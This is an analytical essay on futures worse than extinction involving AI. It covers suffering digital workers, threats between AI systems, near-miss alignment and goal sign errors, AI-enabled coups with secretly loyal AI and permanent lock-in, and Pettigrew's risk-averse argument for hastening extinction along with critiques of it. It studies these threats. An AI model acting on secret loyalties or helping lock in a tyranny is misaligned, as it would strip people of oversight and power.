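The mechanism requires that some software can suffer and that some person or AI has a use for very large numbers of such programs. The most efficient way to make them work must also involve suffering, either as part of how they work or as a side effect. And whoever is in charge must not care enough to use a less efficient alternative.

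Sotala and Gloor give a reason to take the third condition seriously. Pain evolved because it guides behaviour, which suggests that it may be a simple way to do so. A superintelligence that built worker robots or software agents might therefore give them something similar. Sotala and Gloor also draw on a psychological theory that negative emotions prompt narrow, specific responses (fear makes an animal flee), while positive emotions encourage play and exploration and build up an individual's own resources. A controller who wanted obedient workers would have more use for negative emotions than positive ones. The resulting workforce could have bad experiences and few good ones, which would be worse than extinction on nearly every view in the table. The argument is speculative, though, because evolution had no access to most of the designs an engineer could choose from.

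Large numbers of suffering minds could also exist inside simulations. An AI studying human psychology might simulate people in enough detail that they are conscious, then delete them. It might also simulate the evolution of life on Earth, including all the pain of wild animals. Bostrom calls the mistreatment of such minds "mind crime".

An AI could cause this without rejecting human values. If people cared only about humans, an AI that shared their values would be indifferent to the suffering of software. Even an AI that cared about all happiness and suffering might accept some misery to save time. Bostrom once estimated that 10¹⁴ potential lives are lost for each second of delay in settling space, and an AI that took this figure literally might not stop to design workers that couldn't suffer.

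The first condition, that software can suffer, is the most disputed. Anthropic says the moral status of its models is highly uncertain, while Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. If no digital mind could suffer, this mechanism would disappear, and so would most of the largest s-risks, since biological populations could hardly reach such numbers. If only some designs can suffer, the risk depends on how common those designs become. Sotala and Gloor note that large numbers of suffering algorithms would be much more likely to arise by accident if simple algorithms could suffer than if suffering required a special kind of self-model.

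### Threats between powerful AI systems

Suffering can also be a bargaining tool. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill describe a case in which Bob cares deeply about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob hands over some of his resources. If he complies, she will use them for things he considers worthless. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, the animals suffer. Either way, Bob is likely to think the world would have been better without her.

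Now suppose that Alice and Bob are AI systems, or groups of people with AI systems acting for them, and that each controls a share of the resources in space. Alice could threaten to create enormous numbers of suffering minds. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect superintelligence to make contracts that nobody can break. This would help people who want to trade, but presumably also people who make threats, because a threat works only if the victim believes it.

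A few threats, if carried out, could do a great deal of damage. Suppose that suffering counts four times as much as happiness and takes a fifth of the resources to produce. Then each unit of resources spent on suffering cancels 20 units spent on happiness. If 3% of all resources went into carrying out threats and the rest into happiness, the future would be worth 0.97 − 0.6 = 0.37 of what it could have been. At 5%, it would be slightly worse than extinction.

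It is hard to say how likely this is. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they haven't looked into threats in much depth and that little has been published on them, partly because researchers worry that spreading the ideas would make threats more likely. Nobody gains by threatening someone who is known never to give in, but victims who care about suffering may not be able to convince others that they won't give in. A threatener who has committed in advance may also have to carry out the threat even when it gains nothing. Moorhouse and MacAskill also doubt that all parties would accept a legal system that reliably prevented such threats, or that it would be stable if they did.

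### Alignment that nearly succeeds

An AI whose goals have nothing to do with people has little reason to keep them alive, so the usual worry about such a system is extinction. An AI that has learned most of what people value would aim for a world with people in it. If it has got something important wrong, those people may have to live with the mistake for a very long time. Sotala and Gloor use Bostrom's term "flawed realisation" for this, and others call it a near miss.

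Their historical example is Victorian London, where some people opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because it might cause improper sexual dreams, which they considered worse than the pain. An AI that learned such people's values and enforced them permanently would preserve a great deal of pointless suffering. An AI might also learn the wish to see criminals suffer, which is widespread today, and longer lives would allow longer punishments. A more libertarian mistake would be to give everyone alive their own planet or galaxy, with no rules about what happens there. With billions of owners, some would certainly use theirs for cruelty.

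The most dramatic way AI could cause a future worse than extinction is through a sign error. If an AI contains an accurate representation of everything people value and tries to maximise it, a small change could make it minimise the same thing. Yudkowsky has proposed never giving a superintelligence a complete representation of human values. Flipping its goals would then still produce a bad outcome, but the AI would lack the information needed to find one worse than death.

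If near misses are a serious danger, the risk of suffering might rise as alignment improves and then fall once alignment is very good. But a completely misaligned AI could also create workers and simulations that suffer, and nobody has shown that it would create less suffering than a nearly aligned one, so this possibility doesn't show that alignment research does harm. Sotala and Gloor recommend general alignment research, together with safeguards against the worst failures. Their argument does count against the common assumption that every step closer to human values makes failure less bad.

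### Rule without soldiers, officials or informers

Every dictator so far has needed soldiers willing to shoot, officials willing to carry out orders and people willing to inform on others. Any of them may refuse or support a rival, so a dictator has to share some power to keep them loyal. AI that could do all of these jobs would remove that constraint.

A 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examines how AI could enable coups. It describes three risk factors, which Davidson discusses in the podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (AXRP, 2025). AI systems in the army and government might be openly loyal to one person, they might have secret loyalties that their developers built in, or a small group might have exclusive access to the most capable systems and use them to plan a coup.

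Military AI that is openly loyal to a head of state might be enough for a coup. In Davidson's scenario, tension with China leads the United States to automate its military in a hurry. The president insists that military AI should obey the commander-in-chief, as weapons always have. Critics say this would make a coup possible, but they lose the argument. The president can then gradually ignore the courts and Congress, because robots will clear any protesters from the streets. He can do this without a brilliant strategy and perhaps with very little violence.

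AI could also enable companies to stage coups. Davidson knows of no weapons manufacturer that has used its own products to do so. He suggests this is partly because soldiers had to operate the weapons, and partly because several manufacturers would have had to conspire. Neither obstacle would remain if one company's AI operated all the weapons.

Dictatorships usually end, but *AGI and Lock-in*, a report by Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that they might not after advanced AI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly what "advanced AI" means here.) The report counts a feature of the world as locked in once the range of ways it might turn out in the long run has become much smaller. In MacAskill's summary, a dominant power could do this deliberately by training an AI to understand and enforce a constitution, then giving it control of the police and the military.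 The power would store copies of the AI in many places so that no single disaster could destroy them all. As the working AIs learned and changed, it would reload the original to check that they still had the same goals.

This removes several of the usual causes of change. A ruler's death would no longer bring change. If Stalin had been able to upload his mind or train an AI to imitate him, copies of him could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army. Rebellion would be impossible if the ruler could design new subjects to be loyal. New inventions would stop upsetting the balance of power once there was little left to invent. Foreign rivals could still force change, unless the regime ruled the world or defence had become much easier than attack.

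A regime wouldn't need all of this technology at the start. MacAskill argues that rulers who could secure their position for 10 years might use that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it works depends on how quickly the risk of failure falls from one stage to the next. If each stage had a 10% chance of failing, the regime would have a 35% chance of surviving ten stages, or about 10,000 years, and would eventually collapse. If the chance of failure started at 10% and halved at each stage, the regime would have an 81% chance of lasting forever.

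It is uncertain whether real institutions could behave like this. Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* names lock-in as one of the weakest parts of its author's case that this century could determine the very long-term future, and calls his main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* is more thorough, but it still argues about technology that nobody has built. MacAskill responds to the observation that societies have always changed by comparing them to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably until it settles. This analogy shows only that change could stop.

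Solving alignment wouldn't prevent a permanent human tyranny. A ruler who stages a coup with AI that only appears loyal may later lose power to it, but one whose AI really is loyal can stay in power. Davidson doesn't think alignment research makes coups much more likely, because a ruler who wrongly believed alignment was solved would attempt one anyway. But a permanent tyranny does seem to need AI that reliably does what the tyrant wants.

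### Is a permanent tyranny worse than extinction?

MacAskill thinks that the population of a permanent dictatorship after AGI would probably endorse the regime by design, whereas people tend to imagine that most of the population would secretly hate it. The ruler might not even need surveillance, in which case the dictatorship would not be totalitarian in the usual sense.

If such people were content, healthy and free from pain, their future would be better than extinction on most theories of value. It would contain happiness and satisfied desires, and perhaps friendship, knowledge and art. Someone who values autonomy could reasonably find it repellent and still prefer it to an empty universe. It might be only a tiny fraction as good as the best possible future, so the loss relative to that future could be almost as great as the loss from extinction. For a person who weights outcomes by rank,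 however, it matters that this future is better than extinction, because it therefore does not add to the outcomes at the bottom of her ranking.

A tyranny that rests on mass misery is different, and there are some reasons to expect one. The people most likely to seize absolute power are more likely than average to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic. MacAskill gives the example of a dictator who tortures enemies for entertainment. That would be horrific, but unless there were very many victims, it probably wouldn't make a large and otherwise happy society worse than nothing on a symmetric view. The treatment of digital workers might matter far more, because there could be so many of them and nobody else would have the power to object.

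In another interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Davidson says that rule by ten people would be significantly better than rule by one, because ten people would have a wider range of moral views and would have to compromise. They would also be slightly less likely to be psychopaths. He cares less about a ruler's exact ideology than about competence and a willingness to let other views flourish.

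### How AI could prevent these futures

AI could also reduce suffering, starting with suffering that already exists. People slaughtered around 68 billion animals for food in 2012, many of them after lives in factory farms. If AI made it cheaper to grow meat from cells than to raise animals, factory farming could end even if people cared no more about animals than they do now. The philosopher David Pearce has suggested that minds could eventually be guided by different degrees of pleasure instead of by pleasure and pain. Anyone who thinks that animal suffering outweighs the good in today's world should count such reductions in suffering as a very large benefit of AI, and should doubt that a future much like the present is better than extinction.

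Aligned AI might also prevent suffering that nobody intends. Sotala and Gloor give an example from Bostrom's work, a future economy in which most minds are copies of human brains that work constantly. If anxious or miserable copies turned out to be more productive, competition would drive employers who refused to use them out of business. The economist Robin Hanson expects such workers to be mostly happy, but Sotala and Gloor reply that this depends on what is profitable also happening to be pleasant. A superintelligence with good values and enough power could forbid the use of miserable copies. It could also forbid arms races and stop people from creating minds in order to hurt them.

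The weakness of this argument as a case for building AI is that most of these dangers come from technology that AI would help create. A world that never built advanced AI might never have digital workers or simulated victims to protect. The argument is much stronger if someone will eventually build the technology anyway, so that the choice is about who builds it and with what safeguards.

Tyranny is a better example of an existing danger that AI could reduce. Davidson thinks that once AI systems do most of the work of the army and government, they could make a coup almost impossible if they uphold the balance of power. It would be as if everyone in the country were completely committed to democracy. Voters would still need to be able to change the rules, so a majority could choose autocracy, but no small group could impose it.

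Davidson's own estimates allow a rough comparison. He puts the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10% over 30 years, and the risk from existing political trends without AI at perhaps 2%. If the 2% recurred every 30 years, while AI brought a single risk of 10% followed by complete safety, the total risk without AI would overtake the risk with AI after about 160 years. But this comparison is too kind to AI, because a dictatorship without AI would probably fall in the end and one with AI might not. It also assumes that the safe arrangement would follow automatically if no coup happened. (Never building AI might bring a danger of tyranny too, if enforcing a ban required a very powerful state.)

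AI could also help people with different values reach agreements. If most people cared only slightly about digital minds and a minority cared a lot, the minority could pay the majority to treat those minds well, perhaps quite cheaply. Moorhouse and MacAskill see great potential in this kind of trade, but it requires power to be spread widely enough that the minority has something to offer. The need for widely spread power is a serious difficulty for the idea of a single superintelligence that forbids cruelty. A system powerful enough to prevent every s-risk would also let whoever controlled it lock in a tyranny, so the benefit depends heavily on whose values it has.

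Preventing the worst outcomes might be easier than achieving the best ones. A very good future may require an AI to get many details of human values right, while avoiding mass suffering may require much less. Sotala and Gloor therefore suggest research on fallback goals, which are simpler, less ambitious goals that an AI would adopt if its main ones failed some safety test. A fallback goal of reducing suffering could backfire, because other AI systems could threaten to create suffering in order to control the AI.

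### How likely are these futures?

Very few numerical estimates exist, and the ones above measure different things. Davidson's 10% is a guess about one country. He bases it on the lack of regulation of AI companies, the weak constraints on the American executive and his expectation of rapid AI progress. He ranks AI-enabled coups second in importance, after AI takeover and ahead of terrorism with AI-designed diseases, though he says he hasn't thought in depth about the comparison with terrorism.

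A coup in one country would lead to a worse-than-extinction future only if the resulting regime lasted, controlled a large share of the world's resources and depended on mass misery. Suppose the chance of a coup is 10%, half of such coups lead to a lasting regime of global importance, and a tenth of those regimes produce more misery than happiness. The probability of a worse-than-extinction future from a coup is then 10% × 50% × 10%, or 0.5%. If the last two figures are 20% and 2% instead, it falls to 0.04%, and nobody has good evidence for either pair.

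MacAskill estimates that events this century will settle about a third of the uncertainty (strictly, the variance) in how valuable the long-term future will be, mostly through events other than extinction or AI takeover. He supports this partly with Metaculus forecasts, which in 2025 gave a 77% chance of AGI by 2045 and 90% by 2100. His estimate doesn't cover how likely the long-term future is to be terrible.

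There is even less evidence for estimating the probability of s-risks. Sotala and Gloor describe it as comparable to that of extinction, but they don't give a figure. Their evidence is a list of plausible mechanisms. Even if the list is long, the total probability could be low if each mechanism requires several unlikely things to happen. Forecasters have no track record on some of those things, such as whether software can suffer.

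### The objection that nobody wants such futures

The usual argument that these futures are improbable is that people work towards things they value, and almost nobody values misery for its own sake, so good futures should be much more likely than terrible ones. Bostrom also argued in 2003 that a civilisation able to settle space would probably be able to give its members lives worth living.

Sotala and Gloor reply that having the means to prevent suffering doesn't guarantee that people will use them. In 2017, about 795 million people were going hungry while a third of all food went to waste. Better ships made the Atlantic slave trade possible, and modern farming has increased the number of animals that suffer. None of these harms required anyone to want the suffering itself. The effective altruist writer Ben West has a good answer, that people are "not evil, just lazy". He argues that cruel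 practices survive because they are convenient, and that technology tends to replace them with something more efficient, as machines have reduced the demand for slave labour. He concedes that efficiency could sometimes favour suffering, for example in games full of conscious characters.

Shulman offers a more mathematical reason for optimism. Suppose some people use matter and energy to produce as much pleasure as possible, others do the same with suffering, and both take the same resources to produce. These efforts could outweigh everything else that happens in the universe. If people are even slightly more benevolent than cruel, the total will be positive. But the argument depends on symmetry between pleasure and suffering. If the pleasure-makers used ten times as many resources as the suffering-makers, and suffering counted ten times as much, the two would cancel out. The argument also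 assumes that benevolent people are free to act, which they might not be under a dictator. Threats could also produce suffering even if nobody was cruel.

The objection is much weaker against lock-in. Very few people want everyone to suffer, but many want power, and those who have it usually try to keep it. Stalin's Great Terror killed around a million people while removing his opponents. Davidson contrasts this with terrorism, arguing that the few people who would like to kill everyone have little access to advanced AI, while many of those who want more power will have a great deal. This is a reason to take permanent tyranny seriously, but a weaker reason to fear a tyranny worse than extinction, since a ruler who wants power has no particular need for miserable subjects.

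MacAskill takes these futures seriously but gives preventing them lower priority than making good futures better. He expects people to miss opportunities to create good things more often than they create bad ones, and he thinks s-risks are hard to reduce. He adds that he is far from certain. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that one model in his essays leaves such futures out, because it calculates a future's value by multiplying factors between zero and one, which can never give a negative result.

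Whether a cautious person should worry about a very unlikely worst outcome depends on the decision rule they use. Under maximin, they should worry about it however unlikely it is. Bostrom had dismissed maximin because, with extinction as the worst case, it would imply that we should party as if there were no tomorrow. Sotala and Gloor point out that once mass suffering is possible, maximin requires us to prevent that instead. Under REU, the answer depends on the risk function. With k = 2, a worst outcome with a probability of 0.1% gets a weight of only 0.2%. If it is ten times as bad as success is good, it lowers an option's value by 0.02 times the value of success. With the function that puts 67% of the weight on the worst 1% of outcomes, spread evenly within that 1%, the same outcome gets a weight of 6.7% and lowers the option's value by 0.67 times the value of success. Someone with the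 first risk function can reasonably ignore a very improbable future of mass suffering unless it is enormously worse than extinction, but for someone with the second, it could decide the question.

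## The argument that risk aversion favours extinction over survival

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has built a model in which lasting misery is very improbable, but so much worse than extinction that a moderately cautious person should prefer to hasten the end of humanity. He uses it to challenge longtermism, the view that the most urgent priorities are to make humanity's future long and the lives in it good. Longtermists usually argue from expected utility that, because the future could be vast, even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction is worth more than almost anything else money can buy. Pettigrew keeps their values and their optimism about the future, but replaces expected utility with a risk-averse decision rule.

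### Two charities and four futures

Someone with a large sum to give away has three options. She can keep the money. She can donate to the Happy Future Fund, which works to prevent extinction and improve the lives of future people. Or she can donate to the Quiet End Foundation, which works towards a peaceful, painless end to humanity. (Both charities are imaginary.) If she keeps the money, the probabilities are as follows:

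| Future | Utility | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Middling | 10¹¹ | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

One unit of utility is a year of human life at extraordinary happiness. Ten billion people living like that for a billion years gives 10¹⁹ units. The middling future is worth as much as a decade of such life for ten billion people. Extinction is worth slightly more than zero because people would still live through the years before it at a mediocre level.

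Pettigrew makes the happy future a hundred times as likely as the miserable one because longtermists expect the long rise in human well-being to continue. Each charity can change the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and the probabilities of the other three outcomes rise or fall in proportion. Reducing the risk of extinction therefore also makes lasting misery slightly more likely. Pettigrew gave a reason to expect this in an early version of the argument, Cardiff University's *Choosing a future for humanity* (2021): technologies such as AI that could bring great happiness or extinction could also bring lasting misery, and even safety research might produce blueprints for misuse.

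### Why the two rules disagree

Under expected utility theory, a donation to the Happy Future Fund is worth about a billion years of extraordinarily happy life, and a donation to the Quiet End Foundation does about the same amount of harm. For comparison, Pettigrew estimates that saving a hundred young children from a fatal illness would add about 7,000 years of life, at a lower level of happiness.

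Under REU with k = 1.5, the order reverses. The Quiet End Foundation ranks first, followed by keeping the money and then the Happy Future Fund. This level of caution isn't extreme. Someone with k = 1.5 would give up an 80% chance of seeing 100 new species of bird for a guaranteed 72, or a 10% chance of seeing 100 for a guaranteed 4.

We can see where the reversal comes from by splitting the effect of a donation to the Happy Future Fund into its parts. The figures are in millions of units:

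| k | From the happy future | From the middling future | From the miserable future | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (expected utility) | +1,010 | +1 | −10 | +1,001 |
| 1.4 | +14.1 | +1.4 | −14.1 | +1.4 |
| 1.5 | +4.8 | +1.5 | −15.2 | −8.9 |
| 2 | +0.02 | +2.0 | −20.2 | −18.2 |

When k rises from 1 to 1.5, the harm from the miserable future grows by half, while the benefit from the happy future shrinks to less than 1/200 of its former size. The result therefore comes almost entirely from the cautious person giving little weight to a 1-in-100,000 chance of something wonderful, and very little from extra fear of misery.

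### Where the answer flips

Let p be the probability of the long happy future and s the probability of the long miserable one. The happy future has a weight of p^k. The miserable future is the worst outcome and very improbable, so its weight is almost exactly k × s. If survival becomes slightly more likely, p and s both rise by the same small percentage. The weight of the happy future then rises by k times that percentage of p^k, and the weight of the miserable future rises by that percentage of k × s. The factor k appears on both sides and cancels. Since the two futures are equally far from zero, and if we ignore the middling future, the answer flips where

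p^k = s, or k = ln s / ln p

With Pettigrew's probabilities, the threshold for k is ln(10⁻⁷) / ln(10⁻⁵) = 7/5 = 1.4. Including the middling future raises it only to 1.41. Pettigrew states his result for k of 1.5 and above, so his claim is correct but slightly weaker than it could be.

The flip point depends heavily on how likely the happy future is. Suppose we keep it a hundred times as likely as the miserable one, but change both probabilities together:

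| Chance of the long happy future | Chance of the long miserable future | k at which extinction becomes preferable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1.4 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1.7 |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 2 |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 3 |
| 50% | 1 in 200 | 7.6 |

Buchak suggests a limit of reasonable caution that corresponds to a k of about 2.6. If the happy future is more than about 6% likely, nobody who uses a power function within that limit would choose to hasten extinction. Many longtermists are surely more optimistic than 1 in 100,000, and they could accept REU and still reject the conclusion.

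Suffering-focused values instead lower the flip point. If the miserable future is ten times as bad as the happy one is good, the condition becomes p^k = 10 × s, and k falls from 1.4 to 1.2. If it is a hundred times as bad, k falls to about 1, so even someone with no aversion to risk is close to indifferent.

### The premises

Pettigrew sets out the argument in four premises:

- **P1.** The morally right choice is the one that the correct decision theory requires, given some attitudes of the chooser's own and some that morality sets.
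- **P2.** The correct decision theory is REU.
- **P3.** In moral choices, people should use their own probabilities and their own attitudes to risk, as long as these are rational and reasonable, but their utilities should measure moral goodness.
- **P4.** On current evidence, a moderately risk-averse person who follows this method should donate to the Quiet End Foundation.

It follows that the morally right choice for such a person is to help bring humanity to an end. (Pettigrew also gives a stronger version, which replaces the donor's own attitude to risk with a combination of the attitudes of everyone affected.)

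The case for using REU in ethics is that utilitarianism ranks outcomes but has no rule for pursuing the good when we are unsure what our actions will lead to. Utilitarians usually add the rule of maximising expected utility because they think it is the correct theory of rational choice in general. But if a person may rationally be cautious about her own birdwatching trips, utilitarians need some other reason to say that she must be risk-neutral when trying to do good.

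They might find one in how strange P3 is. Under P3, two donors could agree about every fact and value, yet one would have a duty to protect humanity and the other a duty to end it, only because the second was more cautious by temperament. A utilitarian could coherently reply that morality should settle the attitude to risk as well as the utilities, but that alone doesn't establish that the right attitude is neutrality.

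Pettigrew doesn't recommend hastening extinction. He says "I remain agnostic" about what to conclude, and expects many readers to treat the result as a refutation of longtermist values or of consequentialism. In the 2021 version, he says that he doesn't think we have a duty to hasten extinction, and that people who agree need to find the mistake. Mogensen reads him as casting doubt on combining a theory of value with a decision theory and accepting whatever conclusion results.

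### Changing the values

Pettigrew considers several ways a longtermist might change the utilities. Counting animals and digital minds makes little difference, because they could be happy in the happy future and miserable in the miserable one. He adds that while human well-being has risen over the last few centuries, the well-being of livestock has plummeted and their numbers have grown.

Art, science and philosophy are more promising. A happy civilisation would have these higher goods, and a miserable one might lack them without having anything correspondingly bad. If they add enough value, preventing extinction wins again. Pettigrew finds that for a person with k = 1.5 they would have to multiply the value of the happy future by about 2.5, and that for k = 1.6 even a factor of 8 is not enough. (Recalculating from his utilities and probabilities gives slightly higher limits of 2.9 and 9.)

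A third response is that the existence of intelligent beings is good in itself, however their lives go. Pettigrew replies that we value human existence because of what people can do, such as love one another and make discoveries, and that people in the miserable future never fulfil that potential. If human cruelty causes their misery, that may even make the future worse. Others appeal to people's wish for humanity to continue, or to the hopes of past generations who made sacrifices for us. Pettigrew similarly replies that these people want or wanted humanity to continue in a way that is good on balance.

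These replies are persuasive about the miserable future, but they don't address the middling one, where many people would presumably love one another and make discoveries. Because the middling future is so likely, a small bonus there has a large effect. At k = 1.5, a bonus of about 6 × 10¹¹, less than a ten-millionth of the value of the happy future, is enough to make preventing extinction the better choice.

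### Changing the probabilities

Pettigrew also tries different probabilities of extinction. He takes a figure of 1 in 6 from the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord's estimate covers every kind of existential catastrophe over the next century, including permanent collapse and lasting dystopia as well as extinction. In August 2022, forecasters on the website Metaculus put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 1 in 50. For k of 1.5 or more, the Quiet End Foundation wins at every probability. This follows from the flip condition, because a higher chance of extinction lowers p and s by the same proportion, which hardly affects the ratio of their logarithms. At 1 in 6, the flip point is 1.40 instead of 1.41.

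The size of the donation's effect doesn't matter much either. Pettigrew varies the change in extinction risk from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 and gets the same ranking, since a larger change increases the benefits and the harms almost equally.

The result does change in his last test, where both charities spend some of the money on making the future better if there is one. This makes the middling future n times as likely relative to the miserable one, and the happy future 2n times as likely. With k = 1.5, the Happy Future Fund becomes the better choice almost as soon as n rises. With k = 1.7, the Quiet End Foundation remains better until n is nearly 5, and with k = 2 it is still better at n = 9. Pettigrew concludes that for people this cautious, longtermists would have to shift their efforts dramatically from preventing extinction to improving the future.

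But it would not stay ahead much beyond that. At k = 2, the Happy Future Fund takes the lead when n reaches about 9.8, and at k = 2.6, when n reaches about 10.3. By then the chance of the happy future counts for almost nothing. Survival is worth choosing because of the middling future, and the value assigned to that future is the assumption in the model that most needs testing.

### The value of a mediocre life

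The middling category includes a billion years of mediocre life for ten billion people. That is 10¹⁹ years of life with a total value of 10¹¹, so each year is worth a hundred-millionth of a year in the happy future. At that rate, a mediocre life of 80 years is worth about 25 seconds of extraordinary happiness.

This seems far too low. If such a life were worth even five minutes of extraordinary happiness, the middling future would be worth about 1.2 × 10¹², and preventing extinction would be better for every k up to the reasonable limit of 2.6. A donor could ignore the happy future and still want humanity to survive, because a 99% chance of a decent future would outweigh a 1-in-10-million chance of a terrible one.

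The low figure could be defended on the grounds that Pettigrew describes the category as a mixture, which includes futures where many people are miserable, so the good and the bad might nearly cancel out. But a single average would then hide a risk that a cautious person would care about. Suppose half of these futures are somewhat better than extinction and half are worse by the same amount. Someone with k = 2 would give the bad half three times as much weight as the good half, and would prefer extinction on that basis alone. The argument would then rest on the claim that ordinary human futures are about as likely to be bad as good. Some people believe this, but it is a much more pessimistic assumption than a remote chance of disaster, and longtermists have no reason to grant it.

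### Would an ordinary cautious person agree?

Critics have objected that the conclusion is absurd. Ordinary people would think it insane even to ask whether we should destroy the world to avoid a 1-in-10-million chance of a terrible future when a wonderful one is far more likely. Yet the main attraction of REU is supposed to be that it captures how sensible, cautious people choose. If almost no cautious person would accept what it implies, perhaps it doesn't capture their attitude.

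Pettigrew has replied that expected utility also leads to choices that most people would reject, such as pursuing a minuscule increase in the chance of a billion-year future instead of saving a million lives today. He adds that people may dislike his conclusion because they don't share the longtermists' theory of value, not because they reject REU. The critics answer that expected utility has never depended on matching people's intuitions, so counterintuitive results damage it less. They also point out that the argument assumes only that the worst futures are about as bad as the best ones are good, and doesn't require believing that only pleasure and pain matter.

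The critics have the better of this exchange, but their objection works better against the power function than against REU in general. Our evidence about people's caution comes from choices with ordinary probabilities, such as 10% or 50%, and a power function extends the pattern to 1 in 100,000. Other functions fit the ordinary choices about as well. Take r(x) = 0.414x + 0.586x². The table gives the number of birds for certain that a person would consider as good as a chance of seeing 100:

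| Chance of seeing 100 birds | With r(x) = x^1.5 | With r(x) = 0.414x + 0.586x² |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 72 | 71 |
| 50% | 35 | 35 |
| 10% | 3 | 5 |

These two people would be hard to tell apart in daily life. But the first weights a 1-in-100,000 chance at about a three-hundredth of its probability, while the second always weights an improbable benefit at 41% of its probability or more. For the second person, a donation to the Happy Future Fund is worth about 400 million units, and hastening extinction is a terrible idea. So to know which charity a moderately cautious person should support, we would also need to know how she treats very small chances, and few people have a settled view about that.

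One critic suggests that people may ignore very small probabilities. A person who ignored anything below one in a million would disregard the miserable future but still count the happy one, so she would also prefer survival.

### Is lasting misery as likely as the model assumes?

Another objection is that 1 in 10 million is far too high. People whose lives were unbearable could kill themselves, unless their rulers had enough control to prevent it, and rulers with that much control could presumably make their subjects happy instead. Pettigrew has replied that people often go on living when their lives are not worth living, out of hope, attachment to others or the instinct to survive. Suicide would probably not protect digital minds either, since whoever ran them could restart them.

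He accepts that the result is sensitive to this probability, but says that a more risk-averse person would still choose extinction at lower probabilities of misery. This is true if we ignore the middling future. With his own value for that future, it soon stops being true for anyone reasonable:

| Chance of the long miserable future | Flip point, ignoring the middling future | Flip point, including it |
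|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 1.4 | 1.41 |
| 1 in 100 million | 1.6 | 1.94 |
| 1 in 10 billion | 2.0 | over 400 |
| 1 in 10 trillion | 2.6 | over 1,000 |

The critic had in mind probabilities between a thousand and a million times lower than Pettigrew's, which correspond to the last two rows. At those levels, the argument fails for any k that Buchak would call reasonable, even if an ordinary life is valued at 25 seconds of happiness. Nobody can say with confidence which row is right. If lasting misery were more likely than 1 in 10 million and nothing else changed, the case for extinction would be stronger.

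### There may be no quiet way to end humanity

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, object that the Quiet End Foundation could not achieve its aim. Most people want sex and many want children, so humanity is very unlikely to die out by choice. Even the founder of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement expects it to fail, because success would require everyone to take part and nobody to conceive by accident.

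The realistic methods of causing extinction are violent or reckless. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh mention burning fossil fuels as fast as possible, building nuclear and biological weapons for a future war between great powers, and speeding up the development of advanced AI. Each could leave survivors in a worse world. A hotter planet without fossil fuels would be harder to live on, war would damage the cooperation needed to improve things, and AI might take power from humanity without killing everyone. So an attempt to cause extinction might make lasting misery more likely. They add that working directly against the causes of misery could be more effective.

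The model leaves almost no room for side effects of this kind. When the Quiet End Foundation raises the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000, it lowers the chance of lasting misery by only about one in a trillion, because misery was already so unlikely. Part of that benefit offsets the lost chance of better futures. At k = 1.5, the plan becomes worse than doing nothing if its side effects add more than about 0.6 in a trillion to the chance of misery. That limit is about one 17-millionth of the increase in the chance of extinction. At k = 2.6, the limit is still only about one 11-millionth.

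Pettigrew can reply that he stipulated a peaceful and painless method. The argument would then still challenge longtermism, since a theory that favoured extinction whenever such a method was available would still be disturbing. But it would not support using any method that actually exists.

### Why this is not a case for reckless AI development

Someone might still use the argument to defend racing ahead with AI, on the grounds that if extinction is better than an uncertain future, we need not worry that AI might kill us.

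Building advanced AI differs from donating to the Quiet End Foundation. In Pettigrew's main model, a donation moves probability between extinction and survival but leaves the relative chances of the happy, middling and miserable futures unchanged. Advanced AI could change those relative chances too. Rushed AI might bring about misery by several of the routes already described, including alignment that nearly succeeds, huge numbers of suffering digital workers and a tyranny that never ends. Even if these outcomes were far less likely than extinction, their probability would only have to exceed one part in 17 million to outweigh the supposed benefit at k = 1.5.

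Pettigrew also gives extinction a utility of 10⁴ because he assumes that nothing good or bad happens afterwards. That might not be true if an AI killed everyone and built a civilisation of its own. For a person with k = 1.5, causing extinction in this way would be worse than doing nothing if there were more than about a 1-in-17-million chance that the minds in that civilisation would suffer on the scale of Pettigrew's long miserable future, unless a happy AI civilisation was likely enough to make up for it. But a happy AI civilisation would be an improbable best outcome, and such a person gives very little weight to those.

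Practical choices about AI also rarely require accepting more misery to avoid extinction. *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* observes that some measures help against both extinction and totalitarianism, such as pausing AI development to give the world time to prepare, or protecting whistleblowers at AI companies. Someone with Pettigrew's numbers and k = 1.5 would not object to such measures if they reduced the chance of misery by more than preventing extinction raised it.

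## Risk-weighting applied to building or not building AI

To apply REU to the choice about advanced AI, we need a probability for each kind of future with AI and without it. Nobody has reliable figures, so the example below uses invented numbers to show which ones matter.

### Three views of what AI would bring

Let flourishing have a utility of 100, a world like today's 10, extinction 0 and dystopia −100. "Dystopia" here is short for any worse-than-extinction future. Three people agree about the future without AI and disagree about the future with it:

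| | Flourishing | World like today's | Extinction | Dystopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not building | 10% | 80% | 8% | 2% |
| Building, hopeful view | 70% | 10% | 15% | 5% |
| Building, gloomy view | 50% | 10% | 25% | 15% |
| Building, protective view | 70% | 10% | 19% | 1% |

All three think building AI makes extinction more likely, but even the gloomy person thinks it makes flourishing five times as likely. The protective person also thinks AI would reduce the overall risk of lasting tyranny or misery.

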